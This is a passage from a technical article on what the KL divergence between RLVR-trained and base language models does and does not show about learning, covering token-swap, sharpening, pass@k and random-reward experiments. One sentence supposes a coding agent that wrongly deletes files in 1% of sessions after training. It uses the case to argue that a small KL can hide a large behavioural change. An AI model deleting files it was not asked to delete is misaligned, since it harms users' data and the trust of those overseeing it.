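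The reverse swaps are weaker evidence, because it is much easier to spoil a chain of reasoning than to improve one. The inserted tokens were mostly plausible in context, but a control that inserted equally plausible tokens from a third model would help show whether accuracy fell because the swaps undid the training or because they interrupted the reasoning.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by the same team, compares measures for choosing which tokens to replace. Replacing random tokens raised accuracy only slowly. Choosing positions by entropy worked better, and choosing them by KL worked better still. The best rule used the signed log-ratio, replacing a token only if the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. This rule matched the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10% of tokens.

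The KL at a position is therefore not the best guide to how much that position matters. Part of the difference between the rules, though, arises because a KL rule also replaces tokens that already match the trained model's choice. Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the trained model gives one of them 99%. A KL rule replaces every draw at that position, including the half that already match. The log-ratio rule replaces only the other half and produces nearly the same text.

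A training experiment in *Sparse but Critical* also suggests that high-KL tokens aren't uniquely valuable. While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team gave extra weight either to tokens whose distributions had just changed a lot, measured by KL from the previous version of the model, or to tokens whose distributions had changed little. Average accuracy was 45.1% when high-KL tokens got the extra weight and 44.9% when low-KL tokens did, compared with 42.5% for ordinary DAPO.

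### How much the opening contributes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations for one model's improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their hybrid takes the trained model's top token wherever the two models rank different tokens first, and otherwise samples from the base model. In the table, pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

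| How the responses were written | pass@1 | Share of gain recovered | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Base, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | 35.0% |
| Base, forced to open with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% | 36.7% |
| Base, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | −59% | 20.8% |
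| Hybrid | 18.4% | 90.5% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% | 40.0% |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

Every hybrid response to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing that one word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain, so its effect isn't only stylistic. That figure is rough, because adding ", I" to the opening halved the recovery and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

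Some of the benefit may also come from the prompt format. Zhang and colleagues put the problems in a chat template, and in 43% of responses "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the template instead of answering. In another 52% it replaced "To", an ordinary way to start a solution. Forcing "To" every time would show how much of the 35% comes from getting the base model to start answering.

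In the Olmo experiment, the opening alone was enough to match RLVR. That experiment used a different model, an opening found by a search, easier problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 8,192, so the two results don't conflict. An opening's effect has to be measured for each model and task.

### What the later swaps add

With the same opening, the later swaps added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. Each swap both stops the random sampling at that position and supplies the trained model's token. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening and the swap rule but inserted the base model's own top token. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with the opening alone, so the other 3.7 points seem to come from the trained model's choices.

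The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but this apparent habit of double-checking does not seem to explain the improvement by itself. Inserting "Wait" whenever the base model started a heading straight after a formula cut accuracy by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's top five tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

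One of the hybrid's solutions shows why timing matters. The problem asked how many integer pairs satisfy an equation, and the hybrid had counted 51 pairs in one family of solutions and 67 in another, for a total of 118. At that point the base model's top token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check, found that one pair belonged to both families, and gave the correct answer of 117. A fixed rule would insert "Wait" whether or not there was anything to check.

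Most swaps look much less meaningful. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 of them, taken from 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Openings and pause words made up 2.1%, numbers 2.2%, and changes into or out of mathematical notation 11.8%. About 75% were ordinary words, including many paraphrases. Across all the hybrid responses, one of the most common swaps was "Perhaps" to "Maybe". Many swaps like this probably didn't improve accuracy, so the share of tokens that needed swapping may be far below 4%. Swapping one kind of token at a time, such as layout or connectives, would show which kinds the improvement depends on.

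The swaps also nearly doubled the average length of a response, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. The extra length may be part of why the swaps help, but length alone isn't enough. In the Olmo experiment, some openings produced responses about twice as long as those starting with "Okay" and still scored below the base model's normal result.

Sharpening the base model improved accuracy much less than swapping tokens did. Zhang and colleagues used Karan and Du's method to sample approximately from the power distribution with α = 4. This added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling on AIME. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so the sampler may have approximated the distribution poorly for long responses. The ordinary samples were also slightly sharpened, because they were drawn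 at temperature 0.6. These results are evidence against sharpening as the main cause of the trained model's accuracy gain, but they don't measure how much of its KL is sharpening.

### Accuracy without the narrowing

The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 11.0 points. The base model solved 61.6%, and its difference from the hybrid could be due to chance.

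Mixing the two models' complete responses didn't have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues used the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest, the mixture matched the hybrid's accuracy on a single attempt but solved only 61.5% of problems in 256 attempts. These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but the hybrid uses more computation because it runs both models at every step.

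This suggests that some of the trained model's loss of variety was unnecessary for its accuracy, so the KL from the model settling on a few openings could be mostly mode collapse, even if the word "Alright" is useful.

### Did the base model already have the ability?

One common interpretation is that RLVR selects among solution paths the base model already had. In its summary of *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team says the trained model behaves almost identically to the base model except at a few critical decisions. Akgül and colleagues go further and say reinforcement learning for reasoning is not capability learning at all.

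Good evidence supports part of this. The trained model's tokens were mostly among the base model's top few choices, and the base model wrote about 96% of the tokens in Zhang and colleagues' hybrid. Akgül and colleagues also trained base models without reinforcement learning, using a few hundred of the models' own responses. Their method favours tokens that led to correct answers, but only at positions where the base model's entropy is high. On six maths benchmarks, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning.

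However, the trained model supplies every inserted token in a swap experiment, and the swapping rule usually uses that model at every step to decide whether to intervene. Knowing when to depart from the base model's choice is arguably what training taught. Swapping only a small share of tokens doesn't rule this out, because a few tokens can also transfer an ability that the base model lacks.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. They inserted tokens from Qwen3-8B, a much larger reasoning model, into the responses of Qwen3-0.6B-Base. When about 13% of the tokens came from the larger model, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, well above the 43.4% of the small model's own post-trained version. This does not show that the small model already had the large model's ability.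 The choice of positions also mattered. Swapping tokens at about 4% of positions, chosen by how much the models disagreed, worked better than swapping them at a random 25%.

Finding the right positions may be easier than choosing the right tokens for them. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which tenth of positions had the highest KL, using only measures of the base model's confidence. Entropy alone would rank a randomly chosen high-KL position above a lower-KL one about 95% of the time. Akgül and colleagues recovered much or all of the gain by inserting the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high. But the base model could not reliably choose the right token at those positions. Inserting the base model's own top token recovered only a little more than the opening did, and applying power sampling at the predicted high-KL positions gave no improvement.

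The number of choices in a response also matters. The hybrid made about 250 swaps per response, and each inserted token had a base probability of at most 50%, since the base model ranked another token higher. The base model's chance of making all 250 choices by itself is therefore at most one in 2²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10⁷⁵. That greatly exaggerates the difficulty, because many of the swaps were paraphrases and other routes lead to the same answer. But it shows why the base model can have every token of a solution in its top three and still be unlikely to produce the whole solution.

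The results best fit a modest version of the selection view. The base model could usually have written the useful token, and could often continue well from it. Training taught the model to prefer that token in the right context, which is real learning even if every step was already possible.

### Why recovery rates are not causal shares

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating recovery rates as independent contributions that sum to the total gain. The 35% for the opening and the 56% for the later swaps add up to the hybrid's recovery only because they measured the later swaps on top of the opening. On their own, the later swaps might recover more or less than 56%.

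Suppose a base model scores 10%, the opening alone raises it to 13%, the later swaps alone raise it to 12%, and both together raise it to 18%. As with the split between format and content, the order matters. The opening adds 3 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes last, because 3 points of the gain require both changes. Changes can also substitute for each other. If two checks would each catch the same mistake, adding either one recovers the full gain, so their recovery rates add up to 200%.

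The recovery rate also depends on how success is measured. Shen and colleagues report 91% recovery with about 4% of tokens from the larger model, based on whether at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Recovery calculated from their average accuracy figures is only 53%. With 13% of tokens from the larger model, recovery by their measure was 157%, so it can't be read as the share of the performance gap that those tokens cause.

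### From swapped tokens to nats

A recovery rate is even less informative about shares of KL because, as with Lin and colleagues' shifted tokens, the number of swapped tokens doesn't show how much of the KL comes from them. If the base model gives two tokens 51% and 49%, and training reverses these probabilities, the top token changes, so Zhang and colleagues' rule swaps it, although the KL is only 0.0008 nats. An average of 0.01 nats on 6,000 unswapped tokens would add 60 nats.

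The hybrid's KL also can't replace the trained model's, because always inserting the trained model's top token is a bigger change than making that token somewhat more likely. Each inserted token adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the hybrid's KL from the base model, because the base model gave it a probability of at most 50%. About 250 swaps therefore add at least 170 nats per response, whatever the trained model's KL was.

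A swap experiment can still yield a useful KL figure if it samples the inserted tokens from the trained model, as the Qwen Pilot Team did, and uses the same untruncated distributions for sampling and scoring. The chain rule then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{hybrid}\,\|\,\text{base})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ \text{swapped}}\mathrm{KL}_t(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base})\Big]$$

with the average taken over the hybrid's responses. One can raise the swap threshold until accuracy starts to fall, then compare the hybrid's KL with the trained model's. If the hybrid matches the trained model's accuracy at 15 nats and the trained model has a KL of 40, at least 25 of those nats were unnecessary for that accuracy. The remaining 15 are an upper limit on what the accuracy requires, since a better swap rule might reach it with less.

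## Judging a claim that training taught something new

Someone who finds a large KL may conclude that training taught the model something new. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The trained model's KL from the reference is large.
2. So the trained model writes responses that the reference would rarely have written.
3. Those responses differ in content from the reference's.
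4. The reference could not have produced that content.
5. So training taught the model something new.

Step 1 can fail just because of how the KL divergence was measured, for instance if an unfamiliar chat template raised it. Step 2 is sound if "responses" means exact token sequences. At 30 nats, a typical response is about 10 trillion times more probable under the trained model than under the reference model.

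Step 3 doesn't follow, because settling on one of many equivalent wordings also adds KL, and such choices add up over a response. Step 4 fails if the content was rare rather than absent before training. An answer whose probability rises from 1% to 100% adds 4.6 nats, yet the reference model would have given it about once in every hundred attempts. Step 5 holds only if new content is always an improvement, but a model that starts inventing citations is also producing new content.

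### What KL can rule out

KL does limit how far content can have changed. Let *A* be any set of responses, such as all those that give a particular answer, and let *P* and *Q* be its probabilities under the trained model and the reference. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;P\ln\frac{P}{Q}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-Q}$$

The right-hand side is the between-group part of the chain-rule split, where the two groups are *A* and all other responses. The within-group part is never negative, so the total KL is at least as large as the right-hand side. The table gives this minimum KL, in nats, for some changes in an answer's probability.

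| Old probability | New: 1% | New: 10% | New: 50% | New: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a hundred | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

If the KL on a prompt is 3 nats, training can't have raised the probability of any answer to that prompt from one in a million to 50%, because that would require at least 6.2 nats. If the KL is 40 nats, any change in the table could have happened, but the KL alone isn't enough to tell whether any particular one did.

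The bound also gives a minimum probability for an answer under the reference model. If the trained model gives an answer half the time and the KL on that prompt is 1 nat, the reference model gave that answer at least 3.5% of the time. Its chance of producing the answer at least once in 64 attempts was therefore at least about 90%. At 3 nats, the guaranteed minimum is only about one in 1,600 per attempt.

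The cap requires KL(trained‖reference) for the prompt in question, summed over the whole response. KL(reference‖trained) is almost useless here, because raising a probability from one in a million to 50% adds only 0.69 nats to it. An average over prompts is also unsuitable, because it can be small even when the change is large on a few of them.

It would therefore be just as wrong to conclude from a small KL that nothing important changed. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes files in 1% of sessions after training, up from 0.01%. That hundredfold increase requires a KL of only 0.036 nats. A large improvement can also require little KL. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 from 34.5% to 74.4%. By the same formula, a gain of that size could require as little as 0.33 nats.

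Since KL can't confirm that training taught something, the evidence has to come from other tests.

### Can sharpening alone match the gain?

If the reference model can match the trained model's accuracy without any information about which answers are right, training did not have to teach the model how to find them. Karan and Du provide the best-known evidence. Their sampler writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there, and keeps either the old or the new version based on how probable each is under the base model, with α = 4. It does this ten times per block and never checks an answer. On MATH500, this uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

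The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of models trained on maths problems using GRPO. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
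| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of the GRPO gain for both Qwen models. A low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, so much of the apparent gain from training came from sampling the base model at an unhelpful temperature. Beating GRPO on Phi is much weaker evidence, because GRPO hardly helped that model on maths and made it worse at programming.

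Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal distributions, either. With several attempts per problem, power sampling solved more of MATH500 than the GRPO model did, and it matched the base model at large *k*. GRPO must have changed something that power sampling didn't, and that change contributes to the KL.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with task rewards in one reinforcement-learning setup, starting from instruction-tuned models. Some runs gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Others used the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model as the reward, which pushes training towards the single most probable response. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in per cent.

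| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 1 | 47.7 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 |
| Trained to sharpen, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| Trained to sharpen, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Trained to sharpen at fixed length, last checkpoint | 60.0 | 44.5 | – |
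| Trained on correct answers, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 |

Training to sharpen first improved the models and then made them collapse, although the sharpening reward kept rising throughout the Qwen3-4B run. The collapse happened because whole-response sharpening is biased towards short responses. Most of it disappeared when Mittal and colleagues made every training response the same length and ignored the end marker. The Llama model then gained 6.3 points from sharpening, about half of what it gained from task rewards at the same fixed length.

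These results rule out extreme whole-response sharpening as a description of what task rewards do, but they provide less evidence about mild sharpening. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B towards the power distribution with α = 1.25 and no task reward. Its score on AIME 2024 rose to 35.2% and stayed there to the end of training. This improvement was half of the gain from task rewards.

At α = 1, the power distribution is the same as the starting model's, so the table's first two rows should match, but the second is 7 to 11 points lower. The sampler or its settings must have lowered accuracy somewhat. Mittal and colleagues conclude that power sampling is worse than ordinary sampling on AIME, but raising α from 1 to 4 added about five points to power sampling's score.

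*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* questions whether these samplers reach the power distribution. One of them, Power-SMC, writes many candidate responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. With 64 candidates, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, so the final response came from a few near-identical candidates. A simpler method did about as well. It wrote 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and duplicated them. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Ordinary best-of-16, which writes complete responses and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%.

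The same study fine-tuned models directly towards the power distribution. This worked best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose MATH500 score rose from 73.1% to 78.4%. The base version collapsed into very short responses, as in Mittal and colleagues' experiment.

So the exact power distribution is probably not what makes these samplers work. This doesn't much affect a claim about new learning, because best-of-16 also uses only the model's own probabilities, so any accuracy it adds was already available. The comparison takes little enough compute to be routine. It involves tuning the reference's temperature, trying best-of-16, and counting only the accuracy gain that remains. Little may remain on easier maths problems, but on AIME a substantial gap has remained so far, both here and in the power-sampling comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

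### Does the advantage survive many attempts?

Another test gives both models many attempts at each problem. If the reference solves a problem once in 256 attempts, it could already produce a correct answer, even if nobody would rely on it to do so. To estimate pass@k for a problem, one samples *n* responses, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates the chance that *k* of them, drawn without replacement, include at least one correct response:

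$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that RLVR models usually beat their base models when both get a few attempts at each problem, and lose when both get many. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RLVR version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its RLVR version solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers took the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RLVR model's.

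Their results for a single run at different stages of training, in per cent, are more mixed.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The paper describes the base model's lead at large *k* as consistent across benchmarks, but on MATH500 the GRPO model was still ahead at step 150, and so were models trained with five other algorithms. Their leads were 0.2 to 1.2 points, at most six problems out of 500. The steady decline with further training is more convincing than any single crossover.

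We can also translate pass@k into nats. Suppose someone draws 256 responses from the base model and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever there is one. Picking one of 256 makes any response at most 256 times as probable, so the KL from the distribution that supplied the samples is at most ln 256, or 5.5 nats. On MATH500, this procedure would be right 96.2% of the time, well above the GRPO model's 76.3%. A KL of 40 nats is therefore far more than a model needs to choose well among responses the base model already writes.

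The test can detect an expansion. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces stayed clearly above its base model at every *k*, which the researchers take as a sign that distillation added new patterns from the teacher.

They also found that the base model gives RLVR responses a low perplexity, meaning a high average probability per token, and concluded that it was likely to have produced them. That goes too far. A single token with one chance in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only 1.4%, so an average can miss the one step that the base model would almost never have taken. (The comparison also covered just two problems.)

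The RLVR model's lower entropy explains part of the base model's advantage. In the earlier entropy-matched comparison, the RLVR model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Some of what training changed therefore can't be explained by temperature, and it reduced the range of problems the model could solve. This means the residual in a sharpening fit can consist of lost abilities. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not preserve that range. Compared with training without a penalty, pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

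Other researchers have argued that these experiments were too short or too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 training recipe, uses many more steps and more varied tasks, and its developers report that it does extend the range of problems a model can solve. It also periodically resets the reference model, so the KL logged during a run measures only the change since the last reset. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have.

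Problems that combine several skills are a hard case for any test based on attempts. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the reference model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves it 59% of the time. The reference could already get each step right sometimes, but finding a full solution would take more attempts than a normal computing budget allows. Whether to call the trained model's ability new depends partly on *k*, the number of attempts allowed, which a claim should state. The same question applies to the rare chess moves that training brought into a model's top three.

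Higher pass@k at large *k* doesn't prove that training added new content either. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the power distribution with α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large *k*, although that target only sharpens the model's original distribution. Matrenok and colleagues call such metrics the clearest practical proxies for diverse reasoning, but note that they don't prove a model has found strategies outside its original distribution.

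The result also depends on how one samples the reference. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures, plus one attempt at temperature zero. On average, this raised the share of problems solved at least once by 7.3 points compared with 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6. Some of the differences between temperatures could be chance. One AIME problem had two correct responses at 0.7 and none at 0.9, but a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 would produce none in 1,024 attempts 37% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall effect. In a control with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, 13,312 attempts at one temperature solved no more problems than 1,024 did, after a second model rejected answers with invalid reasoning.

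Wu and colleagues then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with further reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, the starting model never quite caught up. With several temperatures, each model failed on three of the 30 problems, and two of those were the same. The comparison was uneven because the starting model had more settings to draw on, but the test is meant to measure what the starting model can produce, and a single temperature would have understated that.

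Small test sets make this harder to judge. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with a checkpoint after 200 steps of RLVR. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so that fall is one problem, from 20 solved to 19. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by as much. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, there is about a 50% chance that only one of two batches of 64 attempts will include a success.

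Verma gives more weight to the fact that the ten problems the base model failed on stayed unsolved after training. But even if training had made a quarter of such problems solvable, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time. Verma acknowledges that the sample is small and that longer recipes such as ProRL remain untested, yet calls the result decisive for this setup and cancelled a longer run because of it. Cancelling the run may have been a sensible way to save money, but the result is almost no evidence that RLVR doesn't expand what a model can do.

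### Do random rewards have the same effect?

A third test replaces the rewards with coin flips and keeps the rest of the training run the same. Every response then has the same expected reward, so the best distribution under a KL penalty is the reference itself, with a KL of zero. Any KL that appears comes from the training procedure, for example from noise in the updates, rather than from information in the rewards about which answers are right.

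*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over several runs.

| Checkpoint | Initial accuracy | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
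| Early mid-training (5 billion tokens later) | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

The random-reward results vary widely across runs and checkpoints. In early mid-training, four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and they account for most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 points in the table. A single high-scoring run is therefore weak evidence, and the control needs several seeds.

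In a more extreme version, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the instruction was random tokens too, no run got above 23%. Meaningless questions and random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so the best run must have drawn on something the model had already acquired. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have learned a better way of choosing its output, which would be close to sharpening.

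By contrast, correct rewards clearly mattered for the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. But 500 steps of reinforcement learning didn't necessarily teach the model arithmetic, since the same training didn't improve the early checkpoint. Pretraining seems to have supplied most of the ability, and the rewards made it usable.

Applying the control to a KL claim requires logging KL in both the correct-reward and random-reward runs. If random rewards produce a similar KL without the accuracy gain, the size of the KL isn't evidence of learning. If they also produce a similar gain, the gain didn't depend on the rewards being correct. A gain that appears only with correct rewards passes this test, but the model may still only have become better at choosing among answers the reference model could already give.

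### KL as a predictor of forgetting

One possible defence of KL is that it would be unlikely to predict forgetting or transfer if it mostly reflected style. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on a new task predicts how much a model forgets, and Huan and colleagues (2025) linked smaller shifts in token distributions to better transfer from maths to other tasks.

Style could produce the correlation between KL and forgetting in at least two ways. SFT on another model's writing teaches both its style and its methods, so longer training would increase both the stylistic KL and the forgetting even if the change in style didn't cause the forgetting. A new style can also lower test scores directly. If a model learns to put every answer in a box, and the grading program for an older task looks for a single letter, the model will appear to have forgotten that task.

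Arbitrary choices may also cause real forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task, KL predicted forgetting well, even though part of the KL could come from an arbitrary choice among equally correct labels. That choice is much like choosing one greeting over another, so KL can predict side effects even where the extra KL reflects no extra learning.

To separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite the training answers in the reference model's style without changing the facts or methods, then train one model on each version. They could then test both models on older tasks with a grader that accepts any answer format. If the rewritten answers lead to lower KL and less forgetting, style was part of the cause. If KL falls but forgetting doesn't, the forgetting has more to do with content or the amount of training.

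### An invented claim, audited

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer trains an 8-billion-parameter base model on geometry with RLVR. Accuracy on 200 test problems rises from 30% to 60%, and KL(trained‖reference) is 48 nats per response. The developer announces that the model has learned new geometric methods, arguing that sharpening can't produce a shift that large.

An auditor first repeats the measurement. The 48 nats were correctly summed over whole responses, but the base model received the questions in a chat template it had never seen. When the base model receives the questions without the template, the KL is 36 nats.

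The auditor then works out, problem by problem, how much KL the change in accuracy requires. The average is 0.6 nats, less than 2% of the 36-nat KL. Using a token-level power fit, the auditor attributes 7 nats to sharpening. Showing the base model three of its own answers, rewritten in the trained model's style, lowers the KL by 20 nats, from 36 to 16. These 20 nats may overlap with the 7 from sharpening, so the auditor doesn't add them. The developer is right that most of the KL is not sharpening, but more than half of the KL disappears when the base model imitates the trained model's style.

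The developer measured the 30-point accuracy gain against the base model sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the base model scores 40%, and picking the most probable of 16 responses brings it to 45%, so half of the gain was available without training. Three runs with random rewards end with KLs between 9 and 15 nats and accuracies between 28% and 37%, so the other half probably did depend on correct rewards.

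With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 170 problems and the trained model solves 168. Although these totals show no expansion, the trained model solves four problems that the base model doesn't. It solves two of them only once or twice, which could be luck, but solves the other two more than 100 times. The auditor gives the base model 10,000 more attempts at each of those two. It solves one 12 times and never solves the other, which puts its success rate on the unsolved problem below about 0.03%.

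The trained model solves that problem in 43% of its attempts, always by reflecting a point across a line before calculating anything. Raising the success rate from 0.03% to 43% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats on this problem. That minimum contributes 0.014 nats to the average of 36 nats over all 200 problems. Leaving out the best evidence for the developer's claim could therefore change the KL figure too little to notice.

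The auditor then adds a hint to the question, suggesting a reflection, and the base model solves the problem in 20% of its attempts. It could already carry out the method but almost never used it on this problem. To find out whether training taught the model when to use reflections in general, the developer would need to test it on new problems that call for one. Until then, the evidence supports the narrower claim that training doubled accuracy, that better sampling from the base model could achieve about half of that gain, and that on one problem the trained model regularly uses a method that the base model hardly ever used without a hint.
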